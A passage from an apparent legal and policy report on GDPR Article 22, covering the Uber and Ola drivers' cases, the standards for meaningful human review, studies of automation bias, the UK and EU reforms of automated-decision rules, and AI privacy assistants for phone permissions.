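The other nine wanted to know how software managed their daily work. Uber's "batched matching" system pairs passengers with drivers, and its "upfront pricing" system calculates the fare before the trip. Ola gave each driver a fraud probability score and an "earning profile", and allocated rides automatically. These drivers relied on Article 15(1)(h), the right to information about the logic of automated decisions, so they too had to argue about the scope of Article 22.

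### The district court believes Uber

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on all three cases in March 2021. Uber told the court that software only flagged possible fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and closed an account only if two employees agreed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* recounts that the court found, based on this explanation, that there had been "meaningful human intervention". The court also rejected the claim about matching and pricing. No human took part in those decisions, but the court was not persuaded that they affected drivers significantly enough.

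The drivers did better against Ola, whose software deducted money from their earnings for rides it treated as invalid. The court held that these deductions were Article 22 decisions. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to such decisions. Ola had to give drivers "the main assessment criteria and their role" in the decision (judgment quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2021). For the fraud score and the earning profile, Ola had to disclose only the data it had used (Eurofound, *District Court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information*).

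A month later, the same court reached the opposite result on dismissals in a separate case. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the short ruling of 14 April, which annulled several deactivations under Article 22 and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts. Uber had not appeared, so the court ruled by default and had no account of human review to examine. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions, but it does show that a court can order a company to undo such decisions, not merely explain them.

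### What the Court of Appeal changed

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed the earlier results in the drivers' cases against Uber. It had the same description of Uber's fraud team in Kraków, but wanted evidence that the team had done what Uber described. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block, and had then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. Nobody had heard the four drivers. The court concluded that the dismissals were solely automated, because Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", a phrase that Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers' lawyers, also quotes.

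The two courts disagreed more about proof than about the meaning of "solely". A rule that two employees must agree does not prove real review, because two people who each approve whatever the software flags will always agree. The number of flagged drivers whom the team cleared would have been much better evidence, but only Uber had that figure.

| Decision | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
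|---|---|---|
| Uber closes an account for fraud | Outside Article 22, because two employees had to agree | Within it, because Uber did not show that the review was more than symbolic |
| Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets fares | Outside, because the effect was not significant enough | Within, because the systems determine drivers' work and income |
| Ola calculates a fraud score and an earning profile | Ola had to disclose the data used, but the drivers had not shown an Article 22 decision | Within, because the results feed into the allocation of work and pay |
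| Ola deducts money for invalid rides | Within, because software alone reduced drivers' earnings | The 2021 finding was not the point in dispute |

The reasoning about pay and work goes further than that about dismissals. A single unfavourable match costs a driver a few euros, which would hardly count as a significant effect. But the system makes these decisions all day, and together they determine the driver's wage. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023), whose title misdescribes the rulings, explains that the companies used the scores and profiles in automated decisions about work and pay rates.

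Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that the court also required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies claimed trade secrecy, but the court held that withholding all of the information was neither necessary nor proportionate, because they could protect their secrets by disclosing part of it. The Court of Justice took a similar position nearly two years later in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The court refused one driver's request in the Uber and Ola litigation.

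The court limited Article 15(1)(h) to Article 22 decisions, as Germany's and Austria's top courts later did. It relied on the English and French versions of the text. Metikoš replies that those versions equally allow the broader reading, and that the Austrian data protection authority had adopted it in 2020.

### Penalties, a fine and a new claim

The drivers won on appeal but still did not get their explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal judgment in the case of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. Ekker, quoted in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, called the company's refusal "highly objectionable".

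A different complaint led to the much larger sanction. In 2020 the French human rights league, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for infringements between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform drivers.

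The fine covers decisions that the appeal judgment did not. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, lists temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivation for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in any of these, and considered the effect significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. A suspension can thus be an Article 22 decision even if a person later decides whether to make it permanent.

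Uber has appealed and disputes part of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's figure of 126 drivers deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021, which the company cites to argue that the fine is disproportionate. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had dropped the policies years ago and now offers human review and appeals. The Board's notice confirms that the violations have stopped.

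The foundation WIE International is challenging Uber's automated decisions about pay and rides in a collective action for everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in any of seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom. In its summons, summarised in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation argues that no exception in Article 22(2) applies. The consultancy Oxera estimated the drivers' losses for the foundation, which was possible only because drivers had obtained their trip data through access requests. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% did, losing an average of £5,337. These are a claimant's preliminary figures, and the drivers in the data may not be typical.

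### The regulators' test

The Court of Appeal's phrase about a symbolic act echoes guidelines (WP251) that the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the EDPB, finalised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The United Kingdom has since put its own definition of meaningful involvement into statute.

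WP251 sets four requirements for human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, have the competence to do so, consider all the relevant data, and have actual influence on the result. Routinely applying whatever the software produces therefore does not count as human review. An organisation can meet the first three requirements on paper with a job description, a training course and a login, but actual influence can be seen only in how cases are decided.

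Uber's fraud team probably had authority, since Uber said it closed no account unless two team members agreed. The team's competence was harder to judge from outside. It lacked the drivers' own explanations, which were an important part of the relevant data. Without them, a detour around a closed road looks like an attempt to inflate the fare. Uber also could not show that the team influenced the outcome.

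The Dutch authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), explains the test in more detail, with examples of what a person can add. A reviewer might see that a warehouse worker flagged for clocking in late had a dentist's appointment, or that a very large amount flagged as a sign of fraud was due to a misplaced comma. The authority thinks a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to consider such things. It adds that review is generally easier to organise for software that follows fixed rules than for machine learning, whose results are harder to explain.

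The test also allows software to choose which cases people examine. In its October 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted automated risk selection without a specific law, provided that a meaningful human assessment follows and the organisation has first examined and addressed the risk of discrimination. A fraud flag that only opens an investigation would fit this model. Uber's system blocked the account before any investigation, so the flag was itself a decision with consequences.

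### Whether reviewers notice errors

The law can require a reviewer to have authority, competence and data, but it takes experiments to show whether that reviewer catches the system's mistakes. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Fair recommendations reduced gender bias in the outcomes, but the participants' own prejudices still had an effect.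 In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people screened job applicants for 16 occupations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the simulated system's recommendations were biased towards one group, they favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased recommendations even though they thought they were poor.

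Discrimination is especially hard for a reviewer to catch because it may not be visible in any single file. A bank employee who sees one rejected woman cannot tell that the system rejects women more often. But reviewers also miss errors that they could detect from a single case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could see the image and were free to disagree. Competence helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

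Two studies are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is likely because they had their own information from the caller and the case records. They were also working in a real workplace, where a mistake could harm a child.

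*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which would persist if a senior colleague replaced the software.

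Reviewers corrected errors at different rates across the experiments, none of which studied fraud teams at ride-hailing companies. They mostly accepted the machine's output when it was their main evidence or when the error was hard to see in a single case. They did better when they had information the machine lacked. The Kraków team had not heard from the drivers, so its conditions were closer to those in which reviewers mostly accepted the output.

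### Does a weak reviewer do any good?

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people cannot perform the oversight that most of them demand. The policies then give false reassurance about flawed software, and the reviewer takes the blame when it fails. If Uber suspends a driver on Monday and a reviewer who approves nearly every suspension reaches her file on Friday, she loses a week's income and gains no protection. A reviewer can also make a decision worse by overruling the software when it is right.

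This is a good argument against nominal review, and the Amsterdam judgment supports it. It is less convincing as an argument against review altogether, since the hotline staff did catch errors and no software knows about the dentist's appointment. The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) names time pressure and unclear systems as things that can affect the outcome. Employers can change both. Taken together, WP251, the Dutch guidance, the Uber case and the experiments suggest that review can protect people if:

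- the reviewer can reverse the result herself, and doing so does not count against her;
- she understands the subject and the ways in which the software tends to fail;
- she has information that the software lacks, above all the affected person's own account;
- she has enough time for each case, and a screen that shows the data in context and not just a score;
- her employer does not push her towards one answer, as in the Dutch authority's example of an insurance intermediary that tells staff not to favour policyholders too often;
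- she decides before the result takes effect, or quickly enough afterwards to prevent serious loss;
- the organisation measures whether she changes anything.

The last condition is the easiest to check from outside. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) mentions two methods from the draft guidance, recording how often reviewers overrule the software and testing them with planted errors. The methods work best together. Suppose a team overturns 10 of 1,000 fraud flags. The software may be excellent, or the team may be approving all but the most absurd flags. To find out, the company can plant 50 flags it knows to be false. If the team overturns 45 of them, the low overturn rate is reassuring, but if it overturns only three, the review is symbolic, even if the protocol requires more.

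If a person really decides, the decision falls outside Article 22, and on the Court of Appeal's reading the driver then loses the right to an explanation of the software's logic. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. If a conscientious reviewer dismisses a driver because of a fraud score, that driver has as much reason to want the score explained as a driver whose case nobody reviewed.

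## Rewriting Article 22: the United Kingdom's 2025 Act and the EU's Digital Omnibus

Legislators began to change Article 22 while courts and regulators were still interpreting it. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but has replaced the article with four new ones that permit most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change for the EU in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EU governments have since scaled back that change, and the European Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

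### What UK law now allows

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025. Its rules on automated decisions, which form Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles no longer limit significant automated decisions to the three exceptions of contract, law and explicit consent. Other automated decisions are lawful because the UK removed the rule against them and kept only two restrictions, although no article expressly permits them.

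Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions based even partly on special categories of data, such as health or religion. Such a decision is allowed if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind it. It is also allowed if it is necessary for a contract, or if the law requires or authorises it, but in both cases the use of the sensitive data must serve a substantial public interest.

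The other restriction bars an organisation from leaving a significant decision to software if it relies, even in part, on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground that the 2025 Act created. This ground covers listed purposes, such as responding to emergencies and detecting crime, and does not require the organisation to weigh its interests against the person's.

For all other decisions, the organisation needs only an ordinary legal ground, which for a business will often be its legitimate interests. The business can therefore automate a decision because software is faster or cheaper, unless the interests of the people affected outweigh its own. A person can still object under Article 21, but only if she knows about the processing.

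Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The last three match the minimum in the EU's Article 22(3), and the duty to inform is an addition. That duty matters more in the UK than it would in the EU because UK law, without the prohibition, depends more on people contesting decisions, which they can't do if they don't know about them.

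The change would affect many of the drivers in the Uber litigation, most of whom worked in the UK. If Uber's software suspended a driver in Leeds today, the automation would not by itself break the law. She would have to argue that Uber had failed to inform her, had denied her a real review, or had no adequate legal ground for the processing.

### "Meaningful human involvement"

Article 22A defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In their guidelines, regulators had long read a similar requirement into the word "solely", and the UK has now put it into the statute. The human must be involved in taking the decision itself, so a decision still counts as solely automated if a human only reviews it on appeal.

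The statute names only one factor for judging whether human involvement is meaningful, the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling. This factor is sensible, because a credit officer who sees only a score has little to contribute. But the article does not mention the officer's authority, training, time or access to the applicant's own account, which is where human review was weakest in the Uber case and in the experiments on automation bias.

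Regulators, ministers and courts have to fill that gap. In June 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, committed to updating its guidance on automated decisions and preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulations which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant. Ministers could use this power to stop companies from presenting a rubber stamp as a review, or to declare a cursory review sufficient. In the latter case, the decisions concerned would lose even the Article 22C safeguards.

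The UK courts also have to decide whether a credit agency's score can itself be a significant decision. They may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, because it dates from December 2023, after the UK had left the EU.

### The Commission's proposal

The amendment the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 would replace only the first two paragraphs of the EU's Article 22, leaving in place the safeguards in paragraph 3 and the limits on special categories of data. In that respect, the proposal is much more cautious than the UK's reform.

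The Commission would merge the right in paragraph 1 with the exceptions in paragraph 2. A significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. These exceptions already exist, but the proposal adds that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

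Recital 38 of the proposal explains that, under the addition, an organisation would not be prevented from leaving a decision to software just because a human could also take it. Where several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should use the less intrusive one.

### What the Council did with it

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, changed its approach twice. Its rotating presidency, held by Cyprus in the first half of 2026, drafts the compromise texts. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, dated 20 February 2026, strikes out the Commission's new paragraphs and recital 38, which would have left Article 22 unchanged. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, called this and other deletions "welcome" in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

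According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Presidency revised the amendment after several governments asked for a compromise. The new text kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions, still framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and left all three GDPR exceptions unchanged. The Commission's point about contracts remained only in recital 38, which would state that the contract exception does not require that only software could make the decision.

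Later drafts changed little. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that recital 38 was revised to state the right itself as well. On 11 June, in the explanatory table of the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the Presidency recorded no change to the article or the recital since the previous draft. It did, however, delete the Commission's plan for binding browser signals from the same text.

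Governments were due to agree on the whole package at the end of June, but Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech association AAVIT. Ireland took over the presidency in July. The member states' ambassadors examined its compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed a negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October. Changes made that month gave trade secrets more protection and required a Commission report on whether the obligations on small companies are proportionate, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

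Neither Rijo nor White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions a change to the rules on automated decisions. The Council therefore very probably kept the amendment in the reduced form it had from April to June. This conclusion is less certain than the account of the earlier texts because it relies on drafts up to June and reports of later changes.

| Version | Basic rule | Contract exception | If a human could also decide |
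|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force | A right not to be subject to the decision, which the Court of Justice reads as a prohibition | The decision must be "necessary" | The text is silent; regulators treat it as relevant |
| Commission, November 2025 | The decision is allowed only on listed conditions | "Necessary", regardless of other means | Irrelevant under the article itself |
| Council presidency, February 2026 | As in force | As in force | As in force |
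| Council presidency, April to June 2026 | The right and the prohibition remain | As in force | A recital says that software need not be the only way to decide |
| Council mandate, October 2026 | Very probably as in June | Very probably as in June | Very probably as in June |

### Does the new first paragraph turn a prohibition into a permission?

EDRi and noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation that brings many GDPR cases, oppose the Commission's amendment. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making". The objection is that the article's first paragraph would start from what organisations may do, and no longer from what a person is entitled to refuse.

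The two versions are logically close, since "you may not do this unless one of three conditions is met" and "you may do this only if one of three conditions is met" forbid the same things. The Commission can even argue that its wording protects people better, because "only where" would state in the article itself the prohibition that the Court of Justice had to infer in the SCHUFA case. Companies could then find the rule without knowing the case.

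The new wording could still affect how judges apply the article. EU courts generally interpret exceptions to a prohibition strictly, so a lender's lawyer could more easily argue for a generous reading if the article said that automated decisions "may" be taken. The proposed recital would support that argument, since it describes such decisions as "allowed" when the conditions are met. The change would also remove the only sentence that describes protection from automated decisions as a right, even though Article 22 is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject.

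These effects are real but hard to predict, and the Court of Justice might well continue to interpret the conditions strictly. The Council's version keeps the right, so the question does not arise. The critics have a much stronger case against the few words the Commission would add on contracts.

### What "necessary for a contract" should mean

Business groups welcomed those words, and they have a good argument. A human could take almost any decision about a contract. Bank employees assessed loans and insurers assessed risks long before software did. If an automated decision is necessary only when no human could take it, the contract exception covers almost nothing, and the EU is unlikely to have written an exception with no use. Under that reading, cautious companies have to ask for explicit consent, which adds another box to tick, or employ people to approve what the software has already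 worked out.

The experiments on automation bias strengthen this argument, because they suggest that requiring a lender to have an employee review the software's decisions may add cost without making those decisions fairer. The applicant would still have her rights under Article 22(3), and a review she requests, in which she can give her own account of the facts, is probably worth more than a routine one she never hears about.

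The data protection authorities interpret necessity differently. Under their 2018 guidelines, WP251, an automated decision is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by other effective means that intrude less on privacy. An automated decision can still be necessary when a human decision is possible. WP251 accepts that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications, but the organisation has to show this with facts about its own situation.

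Under the Commission's wording, an organisation would still have to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective programs, but it would not have to consider the most obvious alternative, which is having its own staff decide. Lenders, insurers, landlords, employers and others who decide whether to enter into a contract could then often justify automating the decision because it is convenient. Both of recital 71's examples, online credit and online recruitment, lead to contracts. In cases like these, the prohibition would do little more than guarantee a review afterwards.

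The wording could also help credit agencies. The exception refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", not "the" data controller that makes the decision. SCHUFA has no contract with most of the people it scores, but it could argue that its score is necessary for their contracts with banks. Agencies can already argue this, but it would be easier if nobody could reply that the bank's employees could have assessed the applicant.

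The authorities delivered their joint opinion on the Omnibus on 10 February 2026, through the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. Ten days later, the Presidency deleted the amendment from its draft. It wrote in April that it had considered the opinion further while preparing the version that restored the amendment. White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as wanting any changes to the GDPR to "actually clarify obligations and bring legal certainty" while keeping a high level of protection.

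The Council's compromise only partly passes that test. Under recital 38, software need not be the only possible way to decide. But the words "regardless of whether" are no longer in the article, so a regulator could still treat the availability of staff as one factor among several. This is close to what WP251 already implies, so the recital would mostly confirm the authorities' approach while reassuring companies that the exception has some use.

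Recitals also carry less weight than articles because they can guide the reading of the binding text but cannot override it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council's drafts trim the statute, expand the recitals and leave more of the interpretation to regulators. This general criticism fits the Omnibus's recital 38, which would not give companies a firm answer.

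The Presidency gave other reasons for its caution in the June note. It wrote that simplification should not lead to substantive revisions of the GDPR's core principles, and that many governments had criticised the lack of an impact assessment. That criticism is fair for the contract clause, since without an assessment governments had no official estimate of how many decisions companies would automate because of the clause, or how many people would then ask for a review.

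### Access requests

The Omnibus could also affect people who want to challenge automated decisions, even if Article 22 hardly changes, because they obtain their explanation through the right of access in Article 15. The Commission proposed to let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive. The Commission's examples of abuse include a person who hopes to provoke a refusal in order to demand compensation.

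Companies could use the same rule against ordinary litigants. The Uber drivers who requested their trip data, for example, wanted better pay as well as better data protection, and a company could call that an abuse.

In February the Presidency replaced the Commission's test with one that requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. Some governments wanted to restore the lower standard of proof. The Presidency warned in June that restoring it would affect how people exercise their rights and lead to more disputes, but it put alternative wording in brackets and asked the governments which they preferred. For the drivers and the people SCHUFA scored, that choice may matter more than recital 38, because the right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't find out how the software reached it.

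The Commission also wants to relax the duty to give people information they haven't asked for, but not for organisations that take Article 22 decisions, which would still have to tell people that they do so.

### Where Parliament stands

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains that Parliament and the Council decide on the Omnibus as equals. The Council's October mandate therefore does not change the law by itself. Negotiations between the two can begin only after Parliament adopts its own position, which, as of October, was due in February 2027.

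The members leading the work for the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier text. However, the draft is not binding, and the file has since drawn more than 1,000 amendments. By noyb's count, which Rijo cites, the centre-right European People's Party alone tabled 248 that would weaken privacy.

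If Parliament follows its draft report, neither it nor the Council will defend the Commission's wording on contracts, and the final Article 22 will probably look much like the present one. The wording could still return through amendments or in negotiations.

### One lender under four sets of rules

Suppose an online lender receives 600 applications a day for loans of €3,000. Its credit officers could assess them all within two working days, but its software decides in seconds and costs far less, so the lender wants to use the software alone. A freelance translator applies, and the software marks her down for irregular income and refuses her the loan.

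Under the GDPR as it stands, this is an Article 22 decision, and the lender needs an exception. It can argue that the automated decision was necessary for the contract, because customers expect an instant answer and it would lose business if applications piled up. That argument is weak on the authorities' reading, since the lender's staff could do the work in two days. Explicit consent is safer. The application form could offer a choice between an instant decision by software and a decision by an employee within two days. The translator, who knows that her income looks odd on paper, could choose the employee. If she chose the software instead, her consent would be freely given, because she had a real alternative.

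In the UK, a lender in the same position can rely on its legitimate interests, without needing consent or contractual necessity, and does not have to offer the choice. After the refusal, it must tell the translator about the decision and let her respond, contest the result and have an employee review the case. If the software uses payments to a clinic or a church in her bank transactions to assess her, the decision may rest partly on special categories of data, in which case Article 22B applies. The lender would probably remove such payments from the data before running the software.

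The Commission's proposal would put the EU lender in nearly the same position, though through a different rule. It would still have to show that the decision was necessary for entering into the loan contract, but the two-day alternative would no longer count against it. A lender plainly needs to assess the translator's ability to repay before lending her money. If two programs predicted repayment equally well but only one read her transactions, the lender should use the other. The lender would have little reason to offer her, in advance, the option of having an employee decide.

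Under the Council's version, the lender could rely on the contract exception with more confidence than it can today, but with less than under the Commission's version. If a regulator argued that the exception didn't apply simply because the lender had credit officers, the lender could cite recital 38. The regulator could answer that the article still requires the decision to be necessary, and ask what the lender's customers would lose by waiting two days. A lender with the same staff and 60,000 applications a day would have a much stronger case for necessity.

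In all four cases the translator can ask for a review after the refusal, and in the EU a second law now also gives her that right. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. The right applies even if the processing is only partly automated, so the lender cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. She can ask for an explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review of the decision.

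For consumer loans, the dispute over Article 22 is mostly about what happens before the decision. Current rules push lenders towards asking applicants whether they accept a decision by software, but the UK's rules and the Commission's proposal do not. The Consumer Credit Directive's right to a review doesn't cover job applicants, so they depend on Article 22 for that too.

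## Assistants that set permissions on phones and connected devices

The phone that gave a weather app its owner's location without asking her contains a privacy assistant, which is software that makes privacy decisions for its user or advises her on them. People need such software because apps request so many permissions. Liu, Andersen and colleagues estimated in *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions* that someone with 50 apps, many of which request two or three permissions, may have to configure 100 or more settings.

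A user who lets an assistant set permissions is interrupted less often but accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. How much control she keeps depends partly on the assistant's average accuracy, but more on which mistakes it makes and whether she can find and reverse them.

### From past choices to a prediction

An assistant first needs evidence about its user. It can ask her questions, such as whether she would let a game use her location, or it can record what she allows and refuses. Answers are available on the first day. Records take longer to build up, but they show what she does, which may differ from what she says. Many assistants also use the context of a request, such as the time, the place and what the user is doing, according to *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025), a systematic review of 41 papers.

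The software then compares her with other people. One method, clustering, groups people with similar settings and gives each group a profile, a typical set of permissions. A new user receives the profile of the group she most resembles. Another method trains a classifier, a program that learns from thousands of past requests which circumstances go with "allow" and which with "refuse". For each new request, it produces an answer and usually a probability that the answer is right.

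Finally, the assistant recommends the predicted choice or carries it out. Some designs do both, acting alone when the probability is high and asking the user otherwise.

The woman with the weather app might have refused her location to two games and allowed it to a map and a taxi service. A clustering assistant could find that most people with similar choices let weather apps use their location, and recommend that she do the same. A classifier could detect a more specific pattern, for example that she refuses whenever an app is running in the background. It would then give the weather app her location when she opens it at breakfast, but refuse it at three in the morning when the app is running in the background.

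### Recommending settings by profile

The idea of profiles goes back at least to *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones* (Liu, Lin and Sadeh, 2013), which analysed the settings of 4.8 million users of LBE Privacy Guard, an app for managing permissions. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) criticised this line of work because people who install such an app care more about privacy than most. Liu, Lin and Sadeh had also removed cases in which someone first refused an app a permission and later allowed it. Such reversals are very common, so removing them makes people look more predictable than they are.

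The Carnegie Mellon team then built an assistant that ordinary users could try. The draft *To Deny, or Not to Deny* describes a first field study in which the team collected the preferences of 84 Android users to build the profiles. The assistant asked each new user three to five questions from a decision tree, with each answer determining the next question. It then assigned the user a profile and recommended settings for the apps on their phone, and later for any app they added.

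In *Follow My Recommendations*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) tested the assistant with 72 people on their own phones. Participants adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. The assistant then sent them a daily "privacy nudge", a notice that encouraged them to review their settings. They engaged with the nudges but changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

The low reversal rate is encouraging, because the nudges gave participants repeated chances to change their minds, but adopting a recommendation does not show that it was right. Someone who doesn't know what an app does with her contacts has little basis for rejecting advice about it, and the recruiters and radiologists in the automation bias experiments often followed plainly poor recommendations. Researchers could test whether people judge the advice or defer to it by planting some bad recommendations, as the Dutch authority's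 draft guidance suggests for testing human reviewers.

The recommendations were also limited because they applied to every use an app made of a permission. Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Best of Both Worlds* that phone settings did not let people control a permission by the purpose of the request. A user who wanted to share her location for a forecast but not for advertising could not set this, so even an assistant that predicted her preferences perfectly would have to recommend something she didn't want.

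### Granting and refusing requests one at a time

Phones usually ask the user when an app first requests a permission and then apply her answer to every later request. If she lets a map app use her location while she is finding her way to a restaurant, the app may also read it a week later while the phone is in her pocket. Wijesekera and colleagues tried to predict whether people would want to allow each request.

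In February and March 2016, researchers installed a modified version of Android on the phones of a research panel and analysed the data of the 131 people who used it for at least 20 days. The phones logged a request for sensitive data about every six seconds per person, far too often to ask about each one. About once a day, the phone asked the participant whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. Across 4,224 answers, participants said they would have refused 60% of the requests. The apps had received the data every time, because the phones asked for permissions only when participants installed an app.

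About 53% of participants either allowed nearly every request or refused nearly every request. The other 47% varied their answers, depending partly on whether the app was visible when it made the request. A system that asks on first use and repeats the answer would have been right in about 93% of cases for the typical person in the first group, but in only 64% for the typical person in the second group.

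The researchers trained a classifier on circumstances such as the type of data, whether the app was visible, and how often the person had refused similar requests. Knowing which app made the request did not help. They attribute this to people judging the role an app is playing. For example, a map app is a navigation aid when it guides someone to a restaurant, but can seem more like it is eavesdropping when it runs unseen.

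To simulate a new user, the researchers started with a model trained on everyone else and added the new user's answers one at a time. After 12 answers, the model's median accuracy was 96.8%, compared with about 85% for asking on first use. For the consistent group, accuracy was close to 100% after six answers.

The 96.8% figure overstates how well the system worked for people who considered the context. For them, the classifier made 43% fewer errors than asking on first use, which implies an accuracy of about 80%. About one decision in five was therefore still wrong for the people with the most nuanced preferences. The researchers also tried to predict new users' choices without asking them anything, using habits such as how they browsed the web and locked their screens. This worked for the consistent group, but for the others it was right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

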